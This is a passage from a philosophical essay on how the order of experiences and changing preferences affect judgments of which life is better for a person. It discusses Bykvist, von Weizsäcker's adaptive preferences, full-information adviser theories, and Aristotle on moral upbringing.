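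There are two natural ways to judge from such a table which life is better. The first uses a principle Bykvist calls World-Bound Well-Being, on which a life is good for someone if and only if they would favour it while leading it. The second uses a principle he calls Dominance, on which if someone would prefer one life to another whichever of the two they led, the preferred life is better for them. Dominance gives no answer about Oxford or marriage, because the preference differs between the rows, but it seems hard to reject when the preference is the same in each.

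Bykvist shows that the two principles contradict each other. He gives the following numbers without a story, but they fit someone deciding whether to take up smoking:

| While | Attitude to smoking | Attitude to not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| smoking | 0 | −2 |
| not smoking | 8 | 6 |

The smoker is neutral about smoking but would hate to go without. The non-smoker likes their life but thinks smoking would be even better. Since the person prefers smoking in both lives, Dominance implies that smoking is better for them. But the smoker does not favour their own life, so World-Bound Well-Being implies that the smoker's life is not good for them, while the non-smoker's life is good for them. A life that is not good for someone cannot be better for them than one that is, so smoking is not better for them, which contradicts what Dominance implies.

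Bykvist rejects Dominance. He compares two lives by the attitude the person would have to each while leading it, and ignores what they would think of it from the other life. This means reading the tables along the diagonal. Sweden is better than Oxford (8 against 0), staying single is better than marrying (6 against −2), and not smoking is better than smoking (6 against 0). In all three cases the person would favour only one of the lives while leading it, so we only need the signs of the numbers. If the person would favour each life while leading it, we would have to compare how strongly two possible selves feel, which was also a difficulty for Pettigrew's weighting of selves. Bykvist thinks people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

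He also considers judging both lives by the preferences the person actually has. But then the philosopher's life is better for those who go to Oxford, and the fiddler's is better for those who go to Sweden. People couldn't use this standard to decide between the lives, because they would first have to know which one they were going to choose.

The problem also arises for theories on which a good life requires both getting what you want and having something worth wanting. If philosophy and fiddling are equally worthwhile, these theories may still have to use your preferences to break the tie, and those preferences depend on which life you choose.

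### Why better information may not help

Bykvist sees little reason to expect the philosopher and the fiddler to agree, even if we count only the preferences each would have if they knew all the facts and reasoned without mistakes. A fully informed person's preferences still depend on their character, and choosing between Oxford and Sweden is partly choosing what character to have. A fiddler who knew exactly what giving tutorials was like might be even more certain of not wanting to give them.

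He allows an exception for desires that are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that the person wants something only if they would still want it once they had it. In the marriage table, the single person favours marriage at 8 but would disfavour it at −2 once married. If their desire to marry is conditional in this way, it will disappear when they learn that they would come to disfavour marriage, and so will the conflict. Bykvist guesses that many people now think of marriage like this. But personal ideals are not conditional in this way. Someone who believes that marriage is sacred does not think its value depends on whether the couple continue to want it, and a person who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which they have become dishonest and no longer care.

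We could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those of someone who knows what is truly desirable and cares about nothing else. But Bykvist points out that the preferences would then be redundant, since what is good for a person would be whatever is desirable. Nor could they favor one of two equally desirable lives, because someone with these preferences would be indifferent between them.

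### Improvement when the measure changes

Economists usually judge a change by whether people prefer its results, which is simplest if preferences stay fixed. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is measuring. He thinks such a rod can still be useful if we know how its length changes.

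His theory is about baskets of goods, but it extends easily to ways of life. If a person keeps the same basket long enough, they get used to it and their preferences settle. He calls these settled preferences the preferences induced by that basket. In an improving sequence, a person starts with a basket they are used to and moves to another only if they currently prefer it. They then get used to the new basket and judge the next move by the preferences it has induced. Every step is an improvement by the person's standard at the time, so we can talk about improvement without deciding which standard is right. But the steps might lead back to the first basket, and then it would be odd to call the whole sequence progress.

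According to von Weizsäcker's definition, preferences are adaptive if two conditions hold for any baskets x and y:

- If a person used to x prefers y to x, then they also prefer y to x once they are used to y.
- If a person used to x likes y at least as much as x, then they also like y at least as much as x once they are used to y.

For example, if someone in Berlin would rather live in Paris, they must still prefer Paris after moving there. The definition allows people in Berlin to prefer Berlin and people in Paris to prefer Paris, so the career choice fits it. It also covers people whose preferences never change. The marriage case does not fit, because the married person prefers being single but changes their mind once single. When preferences are adaptive, the person prefers the new life both before and after each improving move, so Dominance would imply that the new life is better.

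A simplified version of von Weizsäcker's own example with two goods shows how this can work. Suppose that Nora, a hypothetical amateur, spends some of her free time each week on philosophy and some on the fiddle. When she is used to x₀ hours of philosophy and y₀ hours of fiddling, she gives any alternative of x and y hours the score

x₀/x + y₀/y

and prefers lower scores. Her current hours always score 1 + 1 = 2, so she accepts an offer only if it scores less than 2.

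| Hours she is used to (philosophy, fiddle) | Hours offered | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4 | 6, 15 | 12/6 + 4/15 = 2.27 | refuses |
| 12, 4 | 9, 7 | 12/9 + 4/7 = 1.90 | accepts |
| 9, 7 | 6, 15 | 9/6 + 7/15 = 1.97 | accepts |
| 6, 15 | 12, 4 | 6/12 + 15/4 = 4.25 | refuses |

Nora refuses to go straight from 12 and 4 to 6 and 15, but she accepts the same change in two steps and then refuses to go back. No sequence of offers she accepts can return her to an earlier position, because each one raises the product of her hours. When she accepts an offer, x₀/x and y₀/y add up to less than 2, and two positive numbers with a sum below 2 have a product below 1, so x₀y₀ is less than xy. In her two steps, the product rises from 48 to 63 to 90.

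### The two theorems

In Nora's case, the product of the hours is a fixed ranking of her options, even though her preferences keep changing. Von Weizsäcker proves that many other systems of preferences have such a ranking. According to his first theorem, if preferences are adaptive, then no improving sequence is circular. This requires three further assumptions:

- Continuity: a small enough change in the baskets or in the person's tastes does not overturn a strict preference.
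- Non-satiation: people prefer to have more of everything.
- Regularity: take all the baskets that someone with certain tastes finds exactly as good as x, and do the same for different tastes. With two goods, the resulting curves either coincide or meet only at x.

With more than two goods, he also needs to assume, roughly, that if a person can improve from x to y and then from y to z, they can also take a more direct route from x to z, with some mixture of x and z as the middle step.

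The proof is long, but a simpler version shows why the result is plausible. Suppose we could measure satisfaction on one scale whatever a person's tastes, and that people get the most satisfaction from any given basket once they are used to it. Moving to a basket they prefer raises their satisfaction, and getting used to it raises it further or leaves it the same. Since satisfaction rises with each step, the person can never return to the start. The full theorem does not need this common scale.

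The second theorem assumes that improving sequences are free of circles. It also assumes continuity, non-satiation, and that, with constant prices and a constant budget, what a person ends up buying does not depend on their initial tastes. It follows that the person's preferences are adaptive and that there is a continuous function V, independent of their changing tastes, such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improving sequence leads from x to y. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014), the short published version of the argument, accordingly presents the result as an equivalence in which improving sequences are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

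Nora meets the condition about starting tastes. If she has 16 hours every week and starts with 12 of philosophy and 4 of fiddling, she will next choose about 10.1 and 5.9, then about 9.1 and 6.9, and gradually approach 8 and 8. If she starts with 4 and 12 instead, she will approach the same division from the other side. She can do this because she can change her hours a little at a time, which the choice between Oxford and Sweden doesn't allow.

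### Going round in circles

In the marriage case, the person can end up back where they started. While married, they rate marriage at −2 and being single at 0, so they leave. Once single and used to it, they rate being single at 6 and marriage at 8, so they marry again. Each move gains them two points by their standard at the time. If every wedding and divorce costs slightly less than the improvement seems to be worth, they will keep paying to switch. Their preferences are coherent at every moment, unlike those of Carlsmith's traveller, who pays to go round three cities and whose preferences are incoherent from the start. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls preferences like this person's anti-adaptive, and describes people who have them as seeing change as an advantage in itself.

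Adaptive preferences can also lead in a circle if the further assumptions fail. Suppose there are three possible lives, and the person ranks them as follows:

| Current life | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher | fiddler | philosopher | gardener |
| Fiddler | gardener | fiddler | philosopher |
| Gardener | philosopher | gardener | fiddler |

A philosopher becomes a fiddler, then a gardener, then a philosopher again. Unlike the person who keeps marrying and divorcing, this person is glad of each move after making it. Von Weizsäcker uses this pattern to show that his first theorem needs more than adaptive preferences. Bykvist uses the same pattern, with unnamed lives, against Dominance, which implies that fiddling is better than philosophy, gardening better than fiddling, and philosophy better than gardening. So a person can approve of every change afterwards and still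 end up back where they started.

The assumptions that rule out this circle are more plausible for shopping than for transformative experiences. A shopper can buy slightly less meat and slightly more fish, but people usually cannot combine being a parent with being childless, or take a small step towards having fought in a war. The first theorem is therefore least secure for the changes that philosophers of transformative experience care about most.

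### Contentment and cigarettes

People can also adapt to having very little. Von Weizsäcker notes that his term "adaptive preferences" is closely related to the philosopher Jon Elster's use of it for "sour grapes", where people think less of something because they cannot get it. Suppose a girl's family takes her out of school against her will, and years later she is content at home and would refuse a place at a university. A theory based on adaptive preferences may seem to imply that she is now better off at home.

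The theory does not commit von Weizsäcker to this. The woman did not reach her present life by an improving sequence, because she would have refused the change at the time. Her refusal of the university place does not settle the ranking either, since Nora also refused to jump to a life that ranked higher than her own. If the woman would willingly take an evening class, then a certificate, then a degree, V ranks the degree above her present life. The harder case is someone who has adapted so fully that no series of steps she would accept leads out of her confinement. V then ranks that confinement at least as high as an education. Bykvist's comparison may give the same ranking if she strongly favours her life at home. He can answer that her attitudes do not count because they are not autonomous, but he then needs to explain which kinds of adaptation are autonomous, and he cannot get that explanation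 from his tables.

Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, objects that V shows only whether an improving sequence exists. We need a further premise to conclude that the end of the sequence is better than the beginning. Von Weizsäcker does assume that people offered an improving sequence will choose it over staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change. Vanberg finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. He also points out that preferring a sequence is different from judging its endpoint.

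Bykvist's third table, about smoking, shows how much this matters. The non-smoker rates smoking 8 and not smoking 6, so they start. Once they smoke, they rate smoking 0 and not smoking −2, so they continue. These preferences are adaptive and don't form a cycle. A ranking by what the person can reach through improvements therefore puts smoking first, although the person has gone from favouring their life (6) to being neutral about it (0). Bykvist's comparison puts not smoking first, which is much easier to believe.

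| Choice | Adaptive? | Moves that count as improvements | Better life on Bykvist's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford or Sweden | yes | none | Sweden |
| Married or single | no | both directions | single |
| Smoking or not | yes | only towards smoking | not smoking |

Vanberg also worries about coercion. Nora would turn down 6 hours of philosophy and 15 of fiddling if offered them today, but V ranks them above her present hours. A policymaker who treats V as Nora's true interest has a reason to impose the change on her, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. That would be a strange use of a theory meant to respect people's own choices. Vanberg argues that if the aim is to let people choose for themselves, we don't need a single correct ranking, so preferences don't have to be adaptive.

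### Do real preferences go in circles?

The economist Richard Day, in *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, thinks they often do. People seek variety in so much of what they do that he rejects outright the claim that their preferences never cycle. In one of his models, a person's taste for a good depends on how much of it they had last time. Up to a point, having more makes them want more, and beyond that point it makes them want less. If s is the share of their income they spent on the good last time, the share they spend next is

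k × s × (1 − s)

where k rises with the square of their income. If k is 1.5 and they start by spending half their income on the good, the share falls to 37.5%, then to about 35%, and settles at a third. This is an ordinary habit. If k is 3.2, the share ends up alternating between about 51% and 80% for ever. Whenever they have had a lot they prefer less, and whenever they have had less they prefer a lot, as in the marriage case. When k is close to 4, the share can vary without any repeating pattern. A related model produces irregular drinking binges with long periods of near-sobriety between them.

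Von Weizsäcker replies to examples of this kind by taking a longer unit of time. Someone who alternates between meat and fish may have a stable preference for a varied diet, which is obvious over whole weeks. This is a good answer for meals, but it is less convincing for people who keep marrying and divorcing. They do not want variety in marriage, and each time they believe they have finally understood what they want. Similarly, a drinker's average consumption over ten years does not show the cycle that does the harm.

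He also argues that preferences must be adaptive, because anti-adaptive preferences would make human behaviour unpredictable, and it is fairly predictable. Vanberg answers that other theories could also explain this predictability. Day's alternating consumer supports Vanberg, since their preferences go in a circle, yet anyone could predict what they will buy next. Preferences are probably adaptive in some parts of life and cyclic in others, so we would have to check for circles in each case.

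### Other models of preference change

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain changes like these without any change in basic preferences. They argued that everyone has the same fixed preferences and that only circumstances and information differ. On their account, people who follow fashion always want social distinction and keep learning which clothes now provide it. Similarly, the fiddler might always have wanted to master something difficult and have learned in Sweden that the fiddle suited this aim. If so, the fiddler's values never changed, and the order of experiences could not have affected them. But this approach may require inventing a new hidden goal for each case to keep the preferences fixed. It is also hard to apply to heroin, which acts directly on the brain and probably changes what people want as well as what they know.

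Most philosophical models allow basic preferences to change, but they differ on how order matters. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff start from a single changed preference and look for the smallest adjustment that makes the person's other preferences consistent with it. If a summer in Oxford makes someone rank Oxford above Sweden, and a summer in Sweden does the opposite, then on this model the person will end up preferring the place they visited last. Richard Bradley extends the Bayesian rules for updating beliefs to cover changes in how desirable a person finds things.

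Franz Dietrich and Christian List explain a person's preferences by which properties of the options motivate them at the time, together with a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. A person will choose Oxford if moved only by the chance to argue all day, and Sweden if moved only by music. The order of their experiences can affect which properties move them, but any order that leaves them moved by the same properties will also leave them with the same preferences. This holds only if the ranking stays fixed, and it is hard to see why a rational person could never change the ranking too.

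A model based on commitment can produce a lock-in effect. In this model, an experience changes a preference only if its intensity is greater than the person's commitment to their current preference. Commitment is different from strength of desire, since a fickle lover may want someone very much and still change their mind within a week. Suppose that a person is indifferent between Oxford and Sweden with a commitment of 6, that any preference they form will have a commitment of 8, and that a summer in either place has an intensity of 7. The first summer is intense enough to make them prefer the place they visited, but the second is not intense enough to change that preference. They will keep favouring the first place however many summers of the same intensity follow.

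Bykvist takes the attitudes a person would have in each life as given and asks only which life is better, so his account does not compete with these models. Von Weizsäcker's definition restricts how preferences can change, but not what causes the change. A fiddler who learned to hear what is good in the tunes and one who merely got used to them could have the same table of attitudes, or the same improving sequence, so neither account shows which fiddler changed for a good reason.

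### No circles, but more than one ending

Preferences can depend on the order of offers without being circular. Suppose somebody between jobs would prefer either Oxford or Sweden to staying where they are. If the offer from Oxford comes first, they accept it, come to prefer Oxford, and turn down Sweden however often it is offered. If the offer from Sweden comes first, they accept it, come to prefer Sweden, and stay there. Their preferences adapt to the life they have chosen, so which life they end up living and preferring depends on which offer came first.

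Commutativity is a stricter test than the absence of circles, at least for a person whose tastes depend only on their current life. Making such a person the same offer twice in a row has the same effect as making it once, so if order made no difference, repeating an offer later would not change anything either. But suppose a series of offers has led them in a circle. They are back in their original life with their original tastes, so they will accept the first offer if it comes again, and their life will change. Any circle therefore breaks commutativity, while the choice between Oxford and Sweden breaks commutativity without a circle.

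Passing the weaker test still protects people from being led around a cycle of changes they welcome and charged a fee for each one, but it doesn't protect them from someone who controls which offer comes first.

Von Weizsäcker recognises that where people end up may depend on where they start. He describes someone whose budget allows two stable ways of living, one of which ranks higher on V. An improving sequence leads from the lower to the higher, but its early steps cost more than the person has. They could borrow the money, settle on something slightly cheaper than their budget allows, and use the difference to pay off the debt. He expects most people in this position not to know the route exists, and to treat the life they are used to as the best they can have.

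## An adviser who must live every life before judging

Someone who treats the life they are used to as the best they can have may know too little about the others. Many philosophers have proposed that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they were fully informed about every life open to them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has never tried pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it. The proposal draws partly on John Stuart Mill, who compared options by asking people acquainted with both. If the proposal works for Bykvist's philosopher and fiddler, someone who knows both lives thoroughly could judge between them without being confined to either one's point of view.

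### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), relies on what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. Nobody praises, scolds or rewards the person, so that only the facts should change what he or she wants. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it. Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was four. The aversion will probably fade if, each time he feels the urge to cross the road to avoid a dog, he pictures how most dogs behave. In that case it was irrational. His dislike of dog hair on the sofa may survive the same treatment, and would then count as rational.

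Repetition also protects the procedure against some effects of the order in which facts are presented. A fact may make no impression at first because the person has not yet grasped something else, but it can make one when it is repeated. Repetition therefore removes prerequisite effects but not lock-in effects.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines an adviser, A+, who is a version of an ordinary person, A. A+ has unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination and knows all the facts, including those about A's body, psychology and history. Roughly speaking, something is good for A if A+ would want A to seek it, supposing A+ were to take A's place. In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear fluids would help even though Lonnie would find them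 distasteful. So he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Railton asks what A+ wants for A because A+ has different needs. A post on the forum LessWrong that crazy88 co-wrote gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. Their fully informed self already knows, so they have no desire to look it up.

Railton treats the adviser as something like a measuring instrument. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, and Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect this. But giving someone complete knowledge may disturb the psychology we wanted to measure, so Railton says we need a "perturbation theory", an account of how the measurement interferes with the result.

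In a footnote, Railton also considers whether there is a definite answer to what A+ would want. We can often tell how one new fact would change a desire. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Since a large change in belief can consist of many small ones, perhaps we can reason from one small change to the next until we reach A+. Railton says this works only if the order of the changes does not affect the result, which he admits is "a big 'if'".

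### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) argues that many of these theorists have no good reason to bring in an informed self. They hold that attitudes create value, so that something is good for a person because they want it. As Sobel explains the argument, Enoch compares desires to a watch. We change a watch's battery so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and changing the battery would be pointless. Similarly, if wanting things makes them good, it is unclear why anyone should correct what people want. Enoch suspects that the theorists are adjusting their account to fit answers they already believe on other grounds.

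Sobel replies that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object, since a person who wants something because they misunderstand it wants only what they falsely imagine it to be. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that lingering toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. These steps help the taster learn what each flavour is like, and the testers can take them without any view about which one the taster ought to prefer. Sobel says the informed self should have what Henry Sidgwick called "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

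Enoch responded to Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The reply does seem to give a good reason to correct misinformation, even for people who think attitudes create value. It helps less with order. In the ice cream test, we can treat any effect of order as interference because we want to know what the taster likes with a clean palate. Someone who takes in whole lives may come to judge by different standards along the way, and may have no equivalent of a clean palate to return to. Such a person could picture two lives accurately and still have their preference between them depend on which they took in first.

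Sobel also concedes that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide the forecast. Fifteen years earlier, he had argued that it was hard to see how any idealization could do so.

### Living one life after another

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) starts from the premise that nobody can properly evaluate some lives without living them. Paul makes a similar claim about parenthood. If the premise is true, an adviser has to live all of a person's possible lives to compare them. The adviser either remembers the earlier lives while living the later ones, which Sobel calls the serial version, or forgets each life before starting the next, which he calls the amnesia version.

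In the serial version, earlier lives change how later ones feel. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An adviser who has already had many kisses cannot find out what a later one would have been like as a first. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, a master's thesis that defends one kind of informed adviser, describes someone whose possible lives all include 1963. The adviser feels the shock of Kennedy's assassination in the first life and expects it in all the others. Earlier lives also affect a person's whole outlook. Someone who grows up in a remote village and never thinks of leaving has a kind of contentment that an adviser with memories of six cities cannot share. Whatever the order, the adviser can live only the first life without memories of another.

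Connie Rosati, another critic of full information theories, contrasts two lives that show how this can change the adviser's verdict. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) describes them as a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Suppose that Tessa could lead either. In the obtuse life, she tells her friends what is wrong with them and doesn't notice how they take it. Her adviser lives both lives and rates each from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

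| Life lived first | Rating of the sympathetic life | Rating of the obtuse life | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 8 | 3 | be sympathetic |
| Obtuse | 4 | 7 | be obtuse |

If the sympathetic life comes first, the adviser enters the obtuse one unable to ignore the look on a friend's face, though Tessa herself would have been at ease. If the obtuse life comes first, the adviser finds other people's troubles tiring and wonders why anyone takes them on. Both advisers have lived both lives, so it is hard to say that either has more information. Even ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 orders, and no theory of a person's good gives us a reason to choose one order over another.

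A defender may reply that perfect memory lets the adviser correct for order. The adviser knows that the obtuse life came second and can allow for this, much as the observer of the jellybean allows for the red lamps. Railton's A+ also knows the laws of psychology, and so can calculate how the obtuse life would have felt without the memories. But if that calculation is good enough, the adviser could have made it from the start without living the lives, and Sobel's premise is false. If the premise is true, the calculation leaves out what the adviser most needed to learn.

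### Forgetting each life before the next

In the amnesia version, the adviser starts each life fresh, so the order doesn't matter, and regains all the memories at the end. In Tessa's case, the adviser would rate the sympathetic life 8 while living it and the obtuse life 7 while living that. But each Tessa would rank her own life higher, so somebody still has to combine the verdicts. Bykvist's comparison would favour sympathy by 8 to 7, but it assumes the two Tessas use the same scale.

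According to crazy88's summary, Sobel thinks the returning memories also cause problems, because remembering a life from a very different point of view can be quite unlike living it. The adviser may wince at the memory of laughing at a friend's tears, although it felt fine at the time. The order of the memories may matter too. If they return one by one, the first may set the standard for judging the rest, and if they return all at once, it is hard to predict what standard the adviser would use. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser insane. An adviser who stayed sane might still be so used to being perfect that they thought the ordinary person better off dead, just as some of us might think we would be better off dead after a severe brain injury.

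Before the adviser lives any of the lives, we have to decide which version of the person to inform. Sobel calls this objection the problem of too many voices, and Campbell illustrates it with a woman named Susan. She might become an adviser at 5, 20 or 50, and each adviser might recommend something different. Waiting until the end of her life, when she has the most experience, doesn't settle the choice, because there are many old women she could become, each with a different past.

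crazy88 and a co-author suggest keeping the voices separate. Versions of the person from different times and with different histories would sit in a kind of parliament, voting and trading votes. None of them has to forget anything. But none has lived all the lives either, so they may misjudge the ones they missed, and the result may depend on who gets a seat. A parliament of two Tessas would be deadlocked unless one of them cared about something else enough to trade.

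### Can anyone appreciate both lives?

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati doubts that such an adviser could exist. As Norlin explains, choosing between licorice and peach ice cream does not change what the chooser likes, but choosing between sympathy and obtuseness means developing certain sensibilities or letting them die. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who appreciated both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. We could give the adviser a settled character just before the comparison, but then our choice of character might decide the outcome, as the order of the lives did.

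Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine but doesn't show that one is impossible. Campbell considers an adviser who is obtuse whenever he wakes from the lives he samples, and so cannot judge the sympathetic ones fairly. Campbell expects that living so many lives would make him less obtuse. This is plausible, but the adviser still wouldn't be neutral, because Tessa wanted to know whether it would be good for her to become more sympathetic, and he would have become more sympathetic himself before answering.

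Rosati also argues that, even if such an adviser were possible, what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and the adviser may care about other things. Norlin compares the obtuse Tessa to someone who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to. Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), similarly argues that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see why even the counterpart's wishes for that person should matter.

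In a related argument, Rosati objects that the theory identifies a person with their current motivations, and so cannot properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's ideals are among their motivations. If Tessa is obtuse but wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a sympathetic adviser. This seems right, but it doesn't help if Tessa has no such wish.

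### Comparing lives in pairs

Campbell thinks these critics ask for too much precision. His adviser enters two lives, forgetting everything else while inside each one, then wakes up and says which felt more satisfying. The adviser can repeat this as often as they like. A life scores two points each time it beats another and one point when the adviser cannot tell which is more satisfying. For example, suppose the adviser cannot decide between X and Y, or between Y and Z, but finds X clearly more satisfying than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, which ranks the lives even though the adviser was unsure about two of the three pairs.

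The forgetting also answers another of Loeb's worries, that an adviser who goes through lives again and again will become bored or bitter, because each repetition is just like the first time. Campbell admits that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's life and a philanthropist's life at the same moment. But nobody can taste chocolate and strawberry separately at the same moment either, and people still compare them. His adviser would at least compare lives more reliably than we compare two dinners.

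Campbell expects different advisers to agree, because how satisfying a life was to the person living it is a fact about that life, and the adviser only has to report it. If he is right, order no longer matters. But he is asking how good a life feels from the inside, which is an easier question than Railton's. He points out that a murderer's life might be the most satisfying one available, and that the adviser might still not want the person to lead it. Likewise, Tessa's two serial advisers could agree that the obtuse life is more comfortable and still recommend different lives. Pairwise comparison therefore solves the problem of order for people who think that only the feel of a life matters to how good it is, but not for those who also care about what people would want on reflection.

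### Knowing about a life without living it

The simplest way to avoid Sobel's dilemma is to deny that the adviser has to live the lives. Lonnie-Plus knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, and it is hard to see why he would need to drink any. Dougherty and colleagues made a similar point with the Mystery Closet. Some versions of the theory never required this much experience. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Lewis requires only a perfectly accurate imagination, and Bernard Williams only freedom from false beliefs.

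An adviser who learns about lives from descriptions may avoid one kind of order-dependence. "Tessa would be at ease" and "her friends would be hurt" are ordinary facts, and an ideal Bayesian would end with the same beliefs whichever fact came first. But the adviser must also care about these facts to some degree, and no list of facts determines how much. Bykvist's informed fiddler, for example, knew all about tutorials and still didn't want to give them.

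Railton can answer that A+ starts out as A, so the relevant character is the one A has now. He defines what is good for someone at a time by the facts that hold at that time. Different things may then be good for Tessa after ten years of being sympathetic than after ten years of being obtuse, and she may get correct advice in either case. This is consistent, and it may even be true of small things such as which friends to keep. It is less satisfying for Tessa at eighteen, who wants to know which of these two ways to spend the next ten years.

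### Settling for less than full information

A theory can also require the adviser to know less. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the adviser knows everything about a person's options. Rosati might accept a theory on which the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, develops a view of this kind. He distinguishes people's actual preferences, the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers, and the informed preferences they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. He thinks a person's welfare consists in satisfying their informed preferences, and he calls the version based on ideal preferences extreme and untenable. The amount of information needed can vary with the person and the choice.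 Informed preferences must also meet some consistency conditions, though Fumagalli allows them to be partly inconsistent.

Critics object that working out people's informed preferences assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Fumagalli replies that it doesn't require such an agent. He describes a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, under which one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice varies with features of the situation irrelevant to their welfare, such as the wording of the options, it is indeterminate which option is better, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake.

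Suppose that Tessa spends a trial month as a counsellor and another as a consultant who decides which staff a company should dismiss. By this method, counselling is better for her if she would choose it whichever month came first. If she would choose whichever job she tried first, the method gives no answer. This assumes that the order of the months, like the wording of the options, should not affect her choice. But if the month of counselling taught her to notice something about the people she was dismissing, order mattered because of what she learned, and a method that disregards the effect of order disregards that too.

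Fumagalli is fairly confident that such problems are rare enough to manage. He notes that when the amount people will pay for something depends on how it is presented, economists can still state the highest and lowest plausible amounts. He also cites experiments in which people whose preferences went round in a circle were willing to revise them once they noticed. Both points are less reassuring when people's values depend on the order of their experiences. A range that runs from full sympathy to full obtuseness is of little use to Tessa. She also has no circle to notice, because her preferences are consistent whichever order she follows. They conflict only with the preferences she would have had after a different order, which she never experiences.

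Anyone who limits information must also decide where to set the limit. Loeb objects that if we count only the science of a person's own day, what is good for them will depend implausibly on when they live. Fumagalli can accept some of this, because he lets the limit vary with the choice. But he then needs a reason for stopping at one point instead of another, since a person who stops after one persuasive book may want something different from a person who stops after two.

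### Which versions need order not to matter

The theories differ in how much they require of the order in which the adviser lives the lives, because some allow the adviser to return to an earlier life and some do not require a single answer.

| Version | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Adviser who lives each life once and remembers the others | commutativity |
| Repeated exposure to the facts | convergence |
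| Fully informed adviser with one best answer | convergence |
| Adviser who forgets between lives | a way to combine the verdicts |
| Satisfaction compared in pairs | neither commutativity nor convergence |
| Modestly informed preferences | neither, if some choices can stay undecided |

Railton's adviser needs only convergence because he requires only that order make no difference "in the end", and A+ can review everything as often as necessary. Whether people would converge is partly a question for psychology. If Campbell is right that enough experience of other points of view wears away obtuseness, both of Tessa's advisers will eventually recommend sympathy. But they will continue to disagree if the obtuse adviser has permanently learned to dismiss other people's feelings.

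The consequences of failure depend on how one answers Enoch's question about what desires are for. Someone who believes that Tessa's good is independent of what she or her adviser wants can say that at least one of the two advisers is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. But if informed desires create her good, there is no independent fact about which adviser is right, so one must pick an order, combine the answers, or accept that neither life is better for her.

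Railton is willing to accept several equally good answers, and says this would make a person's good "just pluralistic". Tessa's two lives are more accurately called incomparable than equal, at least if neither order of living them has a better claim than the other. If they were exactly equal, adding a slightly nicer flat to the obtuse life would make it the better one. But the adviser who lived the sympathetic life first rated that life 8 and the obtuse one 3, and the flat would not change that preference.

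We can still keep any ranking that advisers would reach whatever order they lived the lives in. The sympathetic life is better than the same life with constant migraines, and both advisers would say so. crazy88 and their co-author hold that a method for finding out what is good for a person can be imperfect, but a theory of what is good for a person has to give an unambiguous answer in every case. That requirement on theories seems too strict, because if two lives are incomparable, a theory that ranked one above the other would be wrong.

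## Moral upbringing and learning to love music

Tessa's two advisers disagreed because the life each had lived first shaped how they judged the second. Parents and teachers often create this kind of effect deliberately. Parents teach children to share long before they explain what justice is, and a music teacher may play the theme of a fugue alone before playing the whole piece. They hope the first lesson will change how the pupil takes the second, and this kind of preparation would be impossible if the order of lessons never mattered.

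### Habits before arguments

Early in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that young people make poor students of ethics and politics because they have little experience of the actions these subjects are about and because they follow their passions. He adds that an older person who lives by passion will learn just as little, so the problem isn't really age. To follow his lectures, he thinks, a person must have been brought up in good habits.

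In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that arguments alone can't make people good. If they could, the people who supplied them would have earned enormous fees. Arguments encourage those who already love what is noble, meaning fine or admirable in itself. But most people avoid bad actions only because they fear punishment, and they don't know the pleasure of acting well because they have never experienced it. Aristotle compares the student's soul to soil, which has to be prepared before it can nourish a seed.

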